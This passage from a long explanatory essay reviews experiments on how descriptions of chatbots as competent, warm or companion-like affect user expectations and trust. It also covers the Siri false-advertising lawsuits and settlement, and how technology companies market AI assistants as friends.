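| Willingness to cooperate, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 4.23 |
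| Interest in trying it, from the description alone | 1.5 | 2.95 | 1.96 | 2.48 |

The results for competence fit contrast theory. People who expected little competence rated the same service as more usable and were more willing to keep it. Their intention to adopt it was 0.83 points higher, or roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a big effect for a one-sentence description.

The results for warmth partly support assimilation. People who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate, wrote more (101 words versus 82) and stayed about four minutes longer. But they were no more likely to want to keep the bot, and their ratings of its warmth after the chat weren't clearly higher than those of the other customers.

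Khadpe and colleagues write that people found the bot less competent than the high-competence descriptions had implied, but on their usability scale the bot did better than expected, on average, in both groups. It exceeded expectations by 1.61 points after a modest description and by 0.48 after an impressive one. The experiment therefore compared a large pleasant surprise with a small one, whereas Luger and Sellen's interviews were about disappointment.

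People who read no description expected a usability of 2.99, almost the same as the 3.10 expected by people who had been promised a competent bot. The impressive descriptions therefore hardly raised expectations, and nearly all of the difference came from the modest ones lowering them. This makes it harder to blame advertising for the expectation gap, since people apparently thought highly of such a bot without reading any description.

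### The promise that wins a trial

The last row of the table shows a problem for marketing. An impressive description nearly doubled people's interest in trying the system, but it reduced the intention to keep using it among people who had tried it. A company can't simply choose the modest description, because its score of 1.5 for interest in trying the system is close to the bottom of the scale. Hardly anyone would have tried the system described as a toddler and discovered that it was good at booking hotels. The score of 4.25 came from people whom the researchers had paid $4 to take part.

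Khadpe and colleagues suggest two solutions, neither of which they tested. A company could advertise its agent as competent and then lower expectations as soon as somebody starts using it, for instance by having the agent explain that it is still learning. Or it could present the agent as a trainee who will become a professional over time. Apple's announcement in 2011 that Siri was launching in beta was a mild version of the first solution.

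The researchers see no such conflict over warmth, since a warm description attracted people and had no measured drawback afterwards. They conclude that warmth is always beneficial, which is too strong a claim to base on one kind of task.

The researchers also asked 50 people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots. The descriptions signalled high competence, at a level between the "recent graduate" and the "trained professional". The description of Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours because it attracted trolls, scored very low for warmth. Xiaoice, a popular chatbot that Microsoft had built with the same technology, was presented as a sympathetic listener. This contrast fits the experiment, but the two products also had different users in different countries, and Khadpe and colleagues warn against concluding that the descriptions alone explain their different receptions.

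### How far this reaches

The hidden workers performed at a human level, whereas Siri and Alexa in the 2010s often failed and users had to keep rephrasing their requests. If a bot can't find a hotel, people will probably abandon it whether or not they expected it to be as capable as a toddler, and a modest description might only confirm their impression that it is useless. Khadpe and colleagues leave failed tasks to later research.

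Newer evidence on how people judge failure is limited. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people tried AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and judged them charitably even when a task failed. One said it was "worth it in every sense of the word". None of them had used an agent before, so novelty may explain some of this reaction, and the researchers did not vary how they described the agents. The study does show that failure doesn't always lead to a bad rating, at least on the first day.

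The chats in the travel experiment were also short, at 15 to 20 minutes. Participants reported their intention to adopt the service on a questionnaire minutes after a successful booking, though none of them could go on using it. They might have felt differently after a month, when they would have forgotten that the bot was described as a toddler and come to expect whatever it usually did.

The groups were small, which also limits a second experiment with about 20 people in each. It used five warm characters of increasing competence. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for a trained professional. Khadpe and colleagues describe a steady decline, but only the toddler differed reliably from any of the others. Perhaps people reward any large surprise. Or they may have found it funny that a toddler knew which hotels in Berlin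 have a spa, and given higher ratings for that reason.

Some of the published statistics are wrong. An F statistic compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. Together with the group sizes, it determines the p value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the description had no effect. Khadpe and colleagues report that competence and warmth together produced an extra benefit for interest in trying the system, with F(1,100)=1.54 and p=0.021. That F gives a p value of about 0.22, which is no evidence of an extra benefit. They report a similar result for willingness to cooperate, with F=6.86 and p=0.001, but the correct p value is about 0.01. Both errors look like misplaced decimal points. The 100 in the brackets is also too high for a study of 80 people.

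These errors don't affect the main findings much. The effects of competence on interest (F=42.96) and on intention to adopt (F=13.31) would be convincing with any plausible group size. The evidence that warmth affects cooperation is weaker than reported, since an F of 5.96 gives a p value of about 0.016 rather than one below 0.01, but this still meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

### When a promise helps

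In other experiments, judgements of ability moved towards the description (assimilation), not away from it (contrast) as Khadpe and colleagues had found. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two online experiments in which some participants read that an AI system was adapting a task to them. The description raised their expectations. In the second experiment, they also rated their own performance higher, although their error rate had not changed.

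Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, then tried to lower expectations. They showed 64 people a letter for a twentieth of a second and asked which of two letters it had been. Beforehand, half read that an AI system would adjust the task to their stress levels and that it had improved other people's performance. The other half read that the system made people perform worse, raised their stress and was unreliable. Everyone wore electrodes on their fingers and did the task with the system supposedly on and supposedly off, although there was no AI system.

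Both groups expected to do better with the system on. The insulting description made no detectable difference, and an online study of 95 people also found that it didn't lower expectations. In the laboratory, both groups did slightly better when they believed the system was running.

This result differs from that of the travel experiment, in which the word "toddler" lowered expectations considerably. The questions may explain part of the difference, because Kloft and colleagues asked people to compare working with AI and working without it, and most people may assume that any help is better than none. "Toddler" also conveys a definite level of ability, whereas people are used to ignoring warnings that a system is unreliable.

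Another possibility is that assimilation is stronger when performance is hard to see. Someone glimpsing letters can't tell how much an invisible system is helping, so they rely on what they expect. A customer can see whether the bot found a hotel with breakfast. If this is right, contrast should apply to most of what people asked of Siri, because a wrong answer about tomorrow's weather is obvious. Assimilation should apply more to the claims now made for AI companions, since users can't easily check whether a product cares about them. None of these experiments tested this directly.

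*From tools to thieves* (2025) surveyed the public on the metaphors they use for AI. People who chose warm and competent metaphors, such as "friend" or "teacher", trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it, while those who chose "thief" tended to distrust it. In the travel experiment, metaphors that implied high competence reduced willingness to adopt, but the researchers supplied those metaphors before use. In the survey, people chose their own, often after using AI, so a good experience may have led them to choose a competent metaphor.

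Findings also differ on whether warmth leads to adoption. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023), a study of voice assistants and older adults, cites research in which warmth influenced people's intention to adopt AI systems much more than competence did. The travel experiment found no effect of warmth on adoption.

### A doctor and an encyclopedia

Most of these experiments used text or a screen, but *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Dubiel and Leiva, 2024) used recorded speech. Its participants, 240 Americans who used a voice assistant every week, listened to conversations between a user and an assistant called Z. Z answered questions about exercise as a doctor or a health encyclopedia, and questions about life insurance as a financial adviser or a calculator. Half the listeners knew which role Z was playing.

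People liked and enjoyed the doctor slightly more than the encyclopedia (5.43 against 5.32 for enjoyment), but their intention to adopt them did not differ (4.92 against 4.86). For finance, the human role made no reliable difference on any measure. Knowing the role also made little difference, except that people were slightly more willing to adopt the non-human versions when they had not been told the role.

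This experiment is a weaker test of a description than the travel experiment, because the replies differed as well as the descriptions. The doctor was encouraging, and the encyclopedia cited the American Heart Association. The participants also didn't use the assistant themselves. The null result on adoption is still useful, because they were experienced users and the study was larger than the travel experiment. Desai and colleagues also cite a chatbot experiment by Jung and colleagues, in which a human role had no significant advantage over a god, an animal, a plant or a book.

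The voice was identical in all four roles, but listeners described it differently. One heard "genuine care" in the financial adviser's voice, while another found the calculator's more clinical and less friendly. They had attributed the manner of the words to the sound of the voice. Natale described something similar in users of Siri and Alexa, who build a character out of a voice and a few hints.

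### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the description "companion", which matters most for newer products. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes about large language models, and the fourth watched no video.

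The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how models learn from text. They differed in one main section:

- The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, using a sentence about a favourite summer activity.
- The tool video listed uses and gave advice, such as asking for the top attractions in Paris instead of asking about Paris.
- The companion video presented models as an answer to loneliness, and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

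Everyone then rated how capable language models were of 40 mental activities, from doing computations and remembering things to having intentions and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly).

| Average on a seven-point scale | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
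| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the overall average by about a third of a point. The confidence intervals do not overlap (2.61 to 2.91 for the companion group and 2.32 to 2.49 for the rest), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is modest. Even after hearing that a language model is like a caring friend, people rated its emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

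The difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the video mentioned, so people weren't just repeating what it had told them. But someone who has just watched a video about caring models may still guess what sort of answer the researchers want, and give it on questions the video didn't cover.

People who watched the companion video trusted models' output least, at 4.31, and those who watched the tool video trusted it most, at 4.77. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, but the companion video did not reliably do so. This is a drawback for a company selling an assistant meant to do errands as well as keep someone company, though the differences are again about half a point.

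### Believing in a mind and following its advice

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by giving 7 seconds at the start and 30 seconds later.

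The companion video again raised people's estimates of models' mental abilities, but it barely changed how often they followed Theta. People who watched it agreed with Theta's answer 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who watched no video, 75.1% for those who watched the machine video and 74.4% for those who watched the tool video. These differences are well within what chance could produce.

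The machine video did have one effect, a larger drop in agreement when Theta contradicted itself. People who watched it agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. Learning how a model predicts words may have made people look harder for mistakes, or at least take them more seriously. The researchers did not test whether it also helped people spot wrong answers that were consistent, because they had picked questions that few people could answer.

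Using Theta also weakened the companion video's influence. People who rated the models' cognitive capacities before the questions gave an average of 5.83, compared with 5.41 among those who rated them afterwards. The tool group showed a similar fall. Half an hour or less with a flawed product can therefore undo some of a video's effect, though Theta contradicted itself far more often than a real model would, which probably sped this up.

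Factual questions are a poor test of the effects of companionship. Thinking of a model as a caring friend may not increase a person's trust in its answers about digestion, but might well lead them to take its advice about leaving a partner. Chen and colleagues say that messages may have a different effect in personal and higher-stakes situations, but they did not test such situations. Theta's answers were also fixed in advance, so nobody had a conversation with it.

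### Fifteen minutes with Jackie

For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character the researchers had created in the companion app Replika. Everyone read beforehand that Jackie was a companion. Half also read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", while the other half read that Jackie was a product engineered to simulate social functions, with no mind or emotion.

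Afterwards people rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two measures. One was connection, meaning a sense of being present and in tune with each other, and the other was whether the exchange could inspire or improve them. Describing Jackie as having a mind raised ratings of connection (p=0.04) but made no clear difference to the other measure. Most averages were below the middle of the seven-point scale, so people who had just met Jackie mostly doubted that it would make much of a companion, whichever description they were given.

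This result is consistent with assimilation, but the evidence is weak. Banks and Li report a difference in connection of 0.42 points, with an average of 2.55 for the "mindless" group. They report the same average for all participants, which can't be right if the other group, of equal size, scored higher. It is also unclear how far people absorbed the description. Those who had read about a mind were no more likely than the others to describe one in their own words afterwards. When they had to pick from a list, 12 of the 23 chose a description with a mind, compared with about nine expected if the text had made no difference.

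People's judgements also varied with what they believed about AI before the experiment. Those who thought it could feel things tended to see more potential for connection with Jackie, and those who thought it could plan and judge tended to see more potential for self-improvement.

Some laws require companion apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Banks and Li suggest that these reminders might take away some of the comfort users get, if thinking of a companion as mindless makes it seem less companionable. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment tested a paragraph that people read before first meeting a companion, and only two of the 46 participants regularly used one. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year has presumably heard that it is software, and a reminder might annoy them or have no effect.

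### Small talk in a shop

Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, found that a friendly manner can make things worse. In four experiments, each with close to 400 people, they showed participants a dialogue with an AI system representing a company. In the first three experiments, some dialogues included small talk and others kept to business.

Small talk lowered satisfaction from 5.79 to 4.91 in the first experiment (0.62 standard deviations) and from 5.90 to 5.27 in the second (0.47 standard deviations). People found the small talk unexpected and awkward. In the third experiment, participants could give the AI system up to ten points that they had earned and believed were worth money. They gave an average of 5.40 points with small talk and 6.03 without it, a smaller difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

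In the fourth experiment, people were much more satisfied when the small talk related to the purchase (4.92) than when it didn't (3.69). A shop selling coffee machines can ask how somebody likes their coffee, but should probably avoid unrelated subjects such as the flu season. The experiment had no group without small talk, so it can't show whether relevant small talk is better than none. The business-only dialogues in the first two experiments scored higher than 4.92, although comparing scores from different experiments is risky.

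These results qualify the advice that warmth is always beneficial. In the travel experiment, the description was warm, but the hidden workers kept to neutral answers about hotels. Customers got a pleasant idea of the bot without having to make small talk with it. Dharmaputri and colleagues put the warmth into the conversation, where it delayed people who had come to buy something. Their participants only read the dialogues, and might have minded the delay less, or more, in a conversation of their own.

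People found the small talk awkward because they expected a sales assistant. Somebody who downloaded an app for company would expect questions about their day and might be disappointed without them. A product's name and advertising don't fully determine which of these a person wants. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which compared users of Replika and ChatGPT, found that people used chatbots for companionship whether or not the maker had marketed them for it.

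## Court cases and complaints over Siri's advertised abilities

iPhone buyers have twice sued Apple over its advertising of Siri. To win such a case, a buyer has to show that the company made a false or misleading factual claim about the product. The first case concerned advertisements from 2011 and early 2012, and the buyers got nothing. The second concerned features that Apple advertised in 2024 and delivered late. It led to a $250 million settlement, which still needs a judge's final approval.

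### "When is St Patrick's Day?"

Frank Fazio, who bought an iPhone 4S in Brooklyn, sued Apple in March 2012. Three other buyers joined the case, and the four asked to represent everyone in the United States who had bought the phone for personal use. The iPhone 4S started at $199 and the older iPhone 4 at $99. The four said they paid the higher price because of Siri, which was the sole subject of seven of the phone's ten commercials. Fazio sued a month before Apple's first celebrity commercials aired, so the case was about earlier ones, in which ordinary people ask Siri about traffic, snow and guitar chords.

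The buyers' *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2013) gives examples of what went wrong.

| Buyer | Request | What Siri did |
|---|---|---|
| Fazio | Which of two McDonald's sandwiches has more fat | Timed out or replied "I don't understand" |
| Carlisa Hamagaki | Where to find two parks in Los Angeles | Paused, then replied "I don't understand" |
| Daniel Balassone | How to play an A chord | Offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" |
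| Benjamin Swartzman | When St Patrick's Day is | Replied that it didn't understand, repeating the question word for word |

Balassone's request failed because Siri misheard it. Swartzman's failed even though Siri transcribed it perfectly. One would expect this second kind of failure from software that was much better at recognising speech than at interpreting it.

Not all of these were things Apple had shown. None of the commercials in the complaint includes a sandwich comparison, for example. Balassone came closest, because he was imitating *Rock God*, a commercial in which a guitarist asks Siri for songs and chords. Jason Gilbert, a Huffington Post blogger, ran a fairer test by repeating that commercial's seven requests word for word. Siri got two of them right on the first try, one of them after a very long wait, though this was only one man's test on one phone.

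### Puffery and the question of how often

Puffery is praise too vague to be a factual promise, such as calling a product "amazing". American courts assume that no reasonable buyer relies on it, so a company can't be liable for it. A specific description of what a product does can be a factual promise, because someone can check it.

Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first applied this distinction to Siri in July 2013. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, she ruled that "amazing" and "impressive" were puffery, but that Apple's scenes of Siri at work could count as specific claims. She also refused to accept, at that stage, that calling Siri a beta protected Apple. The commercials never mentioned the beta label, and on Apple's website it was often in small type at the bottom of the page.

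Wilken dismissed the complaint because the buyers had not explained how the commercials were false. They might have meant that Siri never answered, that it was slower than in the commercials, or that it was less reliable. She allowed them to amend the complaint, and they then claimed that Siri could not do what Apple had shown "on a consistent basis".

At a hearing, Wilken had asked the plaintiffs' lawyers whether Siri would count as "consistent" if it worked 90% of the time, or 50%, and they never gave a figure. She dismissed the case for good in February 2014, in the same court's second *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2014). If "consistent" meant practically perfect, as Apple argued, she thought no reasonable buyer would have been misled, since people know that commercials leave out failed attempts. She now also counted "breakthrough" and the statement that Siri "understands what you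 mean" as puffery.

No commercial had given a success rate for Siri, so if the buyers had named one, Apple could have replied that it never promised that rate. The buyers could still have alleged that Siri usually failed at the requests in the commercials, and Gilbert's test would have given them some support.

The buyers appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit and lost *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016) by two votes to one. The majority agreed with Judge Wilken that the buyers had never defined what they expected. Judge Silverman dissented, writing that the buyers had complained that Siri "did not work as advertised", not that it worked inconsistently. He called Apple's argument "baloney". A refrigerator commercial doesn't state that the refrigerator will consistently keep food cold, he reasoned, but any reasonable person would take that to be implied, especially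 if the commercial shows it working.

Silverman is right that a demonstration implies a promise. The refrigerator comparison is less helpful for judging how strong the promise is, because everybody knows how reliable a refrigerator should be, but hardly anybody had owned a voice assistant in 2011. One could argue from this that Apple's promise was vague, or equally that buyers relied on the commercials more than usual because they had nothing else to go on.

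In May 2016, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to *Apple's Siri*, a page by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The judges had considered only whether the complaint was good enough to proceed, and no court ruled on whether Siri worked as well as it did in the commercials.

### A more personal Siri

In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple presented a version of Siri that would use the information on a person's phone to help them, as part of a new set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. In one demonstration, an Apple employee asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri answered using an email and live flight data.

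The iPhone 16 went on sale that September with advertisements for the new Siri. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes one called "More Personal Siri", in which the actor Bella Ramsey, at an event, notices someone waving. Ramsey quietly asks Siri for the name of a man from a café meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri gives it.

Buyers could not use the advertised Siri features when the phone came out. In March 2025, Apple announced that the features would be late and withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for several months (Fortune, 2026).

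Peter Landsheft sued on 19 March 2025. The complaint, quoted in Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025), accused Apple of creating "a clear and reasonable consumer expectation" that the features would be there when the phone was released. Seven similar cases later joined this one. (Some press reports date the lawsuit to 2024, which can't be right, because Apple had not yet announced the delay.)

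The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, also reviewed Apple's claims and published its conclusions in April 2025. Apple had put the words "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of many features. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) explains that this heading reasonably conveyed that everything below it was ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale. But Apple released features such as image generation and ChatGPT's integration into Siri in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. Apple had disclosed this in footnotes and small print, which the reviewers found neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim.

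The new Siri abilities appeared under the same heading, but the reviewers made no finding about them. Apple had told the reviewers about the delay, changed its promotional material and permanently dropped the "More Personal Siri" video, so they treated those claims as if they had recommended that Apple stop making them. Their findings covered only features that were late but available by the time of the review. Apple disagreed with the findings but said it would follow the recommendations.

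### $250 million, or about $7 a phone

Landsheft's case was simpler than Fazio's in one important way. Fazio's lawyers had to say how often Siri should have worked, but the feature in Landsheft's case hadn't been released, so it fell short of any standard a judge might choose.

Apple still asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the buyers had not shown they relied on any particular statement. The two sides met a mediator three times between October 2025 and March 2026 and signed a *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, which must also cover the lawyers' fees and the cost of running the settlement. The agreement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 there between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, unless they bought it to resell.

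Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July, each claim starts at $25 per phone. The amount can rise to $95 if few people claim, or fall if many do. Buyers don't need to have seen an advertisement, although Fazio's group had been required to identify the advertisements they relied on. Five of the named plaintiffs objected that some buyers' claims were worth more than others, but the judge disagreed because the missing features had the same value on every phone.

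A consumer survey commissioned by the buyers' lawyers estimated that the Siri marketing had raised the price people paid by 5.5%. According to *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, that comes to about $2.26 billion for 37 million phones at an average price of roughly $1,110. The $250 million settlement is about 11% of that amount. Spread over all the phones, it would be less than $7 each before fees, which Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) puts at an estimated $70 million.

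People who file claims will probably get much more, because most eligible buyers won't file. Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that the buyers' lawyers told the court in November that claimants were likely to get at least $61.06 a phone, the full amount of the supposed overpayment. Lake also cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that the payment would be $25 with about 7 million claims and $95 with about 1.8 million. By the same arithmetic, a payment of $61 means just under 3 million claims, so the owners of more than nine in ten eligible phones would get nothing.

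Claims are due by 21 December 2026. Nobody will be paid before 2027, and any payment depends on the judge's final approval. The July order set the hearing for 29 September 2027, but Lake gives the date as 24 February 2027.

Apple denies doing anything wrong. It told Reuters that it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" to concentrate on its work, and according to the agreement, it had already delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features. This is a fair point about the phone as a whole, but it offers little to people who bought it for the new Siri. The software developer Michael Tsai, in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026), thought $25 was inadequate for someone who had spent over $800 to get those features, but he couldn't think of a good remedy. Letting people return the phone months later wouldn't help much, because most would no longer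 have their old one.

### What arrived in September 2026

Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, came out two years after the iPhone 16. The table compares it with three Siri abilities that the advertising reviewers had named and that Apple had listed under "Available Now". The recipe example, in which Siri AI helps to prepare for a relative's visit, comes from MacDailyNews.

| Ability | What Apple promised in 2024 | Siri AI in 2026 |
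|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Answers drawn from the user's own messages, emails and other records | Finds a relative's suggestion in a message and the family recipe in an old email |
| Cross-app actions | Tasks that involve more than one app | Puts the recipe's ingredients on a grocery list |
| Onscreen awareness | Requests about whatever is on the screen | Included, and covered in reviews of the new software |

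In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) discusses onscreen awareness and personal context together, as part of Siri's role as a general assistant. So all three abilities did eventually appear. The recipe example comes from the publicity, though, and Apple's 2011 commercials also made Siri look good.

Independent reviewers were mostly positive about the new Siri. Wirth (2026) tried an early version in June for *We Tried The New Siri Beta* and judged that Siri was finally catching up with the promises of 2024. After a month with the test version, Viticci called it "a much better Siri" in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026). Christoffel was even more positive in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* (2026).

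Christoffel and Viticci write for sites devoted to Apple's products, and they were comparing Siri AI with a predecessor that people had complained about for years. They may also have had modest expectations after two years of delays. In the experiment with the travel bot, people who expected little gave the same service higher ratings. Low expectations could have made these reviews more favorable too, even if Siri AI is a big improvement.

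The closest thing to an answer to Wilken's question comes from the technology journalist David Pogue, who tried 125 requests in the week of the release. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reported the results. If the title is a fair summary, at least four in five requests worked, far more than the two in seven that worked for Gilbert in 2012. But Pogue chose his own requests, whereas Gilbert used Apple's. Measuring Siri AI's reliability would require repeating the same requests on many people's phones, with their own messages and calendars.

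Apple released Siri AI as a beta, as it had the original Siri. This time, the phone had the advertised features.

### Promises that a court can check

In both cases the buyers said that Siri had failed as an assistant. None of them complained that it was a poor companion, and Apple had given them little reason to. In "More Personal Siri", "personal" referred to the user's records rather than to a closer relationship with the user. Ramsey wanted a name, which is the kind of help a secretary might give. Apple described Siri AI in 2026 as a way to find information and get things done, much as it had described Siri in 2011.

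The closest Apple came to a warmer claim in the evidence was a line from its 2011 launch video, in which Scott Forstall called Siri an "amazing assistant that listens to you, understands you". Wilken cited the line as an example of general marketing rather than a demonstration of what Siri could do. Listening and understanding are probably the most important qualities anyone could attribute to a friend, but the line could not support a legal claim because no one could say what would make it false.

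Apple advertised features as "Available Now" when they weren't, and anyone with the phone could confirm this. The judge's preliminary approval of the $250 million settlement states that it is not a finding of liability, and the agreement bars the lawyers on both sides from suggesting that anything was proved about Apple's conduct. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and the sum is small for Apple.

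The lack of rulings about friendship isn't evidence that companies have been honest about it either. Anyone suing because an assistant didn't really care about them would first have to define caring and explain how the product fell short. Fazio and the other plaintiffs couldn't do the equivalent even for a question about where to find a park.

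## What companies now promise of AI companions

Since 2023, technology companies have used the words "friend" and "companion" much more freely than Apple and Amazon did in the 2010s, but the products they describe differ from one another. Some companies promise an agent that knows its owner well enough to run errands before being asked. Others promise a general assistant that is also good company, and a few sell a relationship with the AI as the product.

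### An agent that knows its owner

In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* that within five years people would tell their devices what they wanted instead of picking apps. He defined an agent as software that responds to ordinary language and can do many tasks because it knows its user. If a friend had surgery, the agent would offer to send flowers and then order them. If you wanted to see an old roommate, it would find a time with the roommate's agent and remind you beforehand that their eldest child had just started college.

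Gates wrote in 2023 that only another human being could then help in this way, "like a close friend or personal assistant". He mostly promised the assistant in his essay, and Fortune (2023) read it as a forecast of an executive assistant for everyone. The friends in his examples are human, and the agent helps its owner keep up with them. Gates asked, but didn't answer, whether flowers would mean as much to a friend who knew that an agent had remembered their birthday and sent them. He came closest to describing a confidant in a passage on mental health, where an agent would know a patient's life history and relationships and "never get impatient".

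VentureBeat pointed out that Gates had a financial interest in personal AI and had not mentioned it in his forecast. He was an investor in Inflection, the start-up behind a chatbot called Pi.

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. In its launch text, which it updated in July 2026, Amazon (2025) promises that Alexa+ "helps you get things done" and that "all you have to do is ask". Apple used almost the same words in its press release for the first Siri. Amazon also says that Alexa+ "understands what you mean", a phrase that Judge Wilken classed as puffery when Apple used it.

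The comparison with a friend is newer. Amazon writes that a conversation with Alexa+ feels "more like engaging with an insightful friend" than like using technology. The comparison describes the product's manner, and most of Amazon's page is about groceries, music and getting an oven repaired. Customers can choose one of four personality styles (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy), which alter the tone "without changing her capabilities". Amazon is unusually frank here in telling customers that personality and ability are separate. Many of the people Luger and Sellen interviewed had taken an assistant's wit as a sign of its ability.

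Amazon promises that Alexa+ will remember more than earlier versions did. It can use what its owner has bought and listened to, and the owner can tell it about family recipes or allergies. If asked to plan a family dinner, it could suggest a restaurant that suits a vegetarian daughter and a partner who avoids gluten. It can also speak first, to suggest leaving early because of traffic or to mention that a gift is on sale. Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* (2025) reports that Amazon's head of devices, Panos Panay, showed at the launch that users need to say "Alexa" only once per conversation and that the software could respond to their tone and mood.

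Amazon says Alexa+ also "disappears when you don't" need it, which is more desirable in a servant than in a friend. In a shorter description on its site, Amazon doesn't mention a friend and calls the product a "personal AI assistant that gets things done".

### Good company with a to-do list

Inflection released Pi, short for "personal intelligence", in May 2023 and promoted it as a kind and supportive companion that asked people about themselves. In March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, moved to Microsoft to run Copilot, its general assistant (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Microsoft redesigned Copilot that October, and TelecomLive's *Read Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman's memo on the future of AI* noted its resemblance to Pi.

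Suleyman (2024) introduced the redesign in *An AI companion for everyone*, promising that Copilot would be "in your corner, by your side". It would accompany people to a doctor's appointment and take notes, share the work of planning a child's birthday party, and help them think through a difficult decision at the end of the day. A good secretary could do the first two, but most people would take the decision to a friend. Suleyman wrote nearly all of this in the future tense and described the actual release as "only the first careful steps". The next month, he told an audience in Bengaluru that companions would create "a new class of digital experience" (Microsoft, 2024).

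Microsoft's *Your AI Companion* (2025), published in April, announced a memory feature for Copilot, which the company called essential to "a true AI companion". With permission, Copilot would remember the name of a user's dog, a tricky project at work or a nephew's birthday. Suleyman wrote that it remembers "not just what you said, but who you are", and recommended it for when "you fancy just downloading after a hard day". Microsoft said Copilot could also make dinner reservations, provide price alerts and send "a thoughtful gift to a friend". One launch partner was a florist, so Microsoft was already selling something close to Gates's example.

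Some customers didn't want a friend. The headline of *Microsoft AI CEO says Copilot will evolve into a companion* quotes a complaint that the redesigned Copilot "tries to be my friend when I need it to be a tool". People in experiments by Dharmaputri and colleagues reacted in much the same way to small talk from a shop's AI system.

OpenAI's best-known promise of companionship was a one-word post on X by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT that laughed, joked and could be interrupted, he posted "her". In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson, which turns out to be in love with hundreds of other people and leaves. Altman presumably meant the voice and not the plot, and his post made no claim that anybody could check. Johansson then said that she had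 turned down a request to be the voice of ChatGPT and was shocked by how much one of its voices sounded like her. OpenAI withdrew that voice but said it belonged to another actor.

### Fewer than three friends

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed AI friends in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about fifteen. Many reports interpreted this as a plan to make up the difference with AI friends.

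Zuckerberg's remarks were milder in context. Patel had asked about people forming relationships with AI, and Zuckerberg replied that it probably would not replace relationships in person, which he considered better when people can have them. He argued that many people have less company than they want, and that society would in time find words for why AI company is valuable to them. Much of his argument still depends on the figures, because they present friendship as a quantity in short supply. A person who wants twelve more friends may want people who would give practical help, such as helping them move house.

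Other companies have gone further. Replika has sold an AI friend since 2017. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its chatbot, Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious young woman drawn in an anime style whose affection score rises as the user talks to her. Character.AI lets users talk to characters that other users have created. Many people treat these characters as companions, but the company has long displayed a notice that what they say is made up, so it sells fiction at least as much as friendship.

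### The Friend pendant

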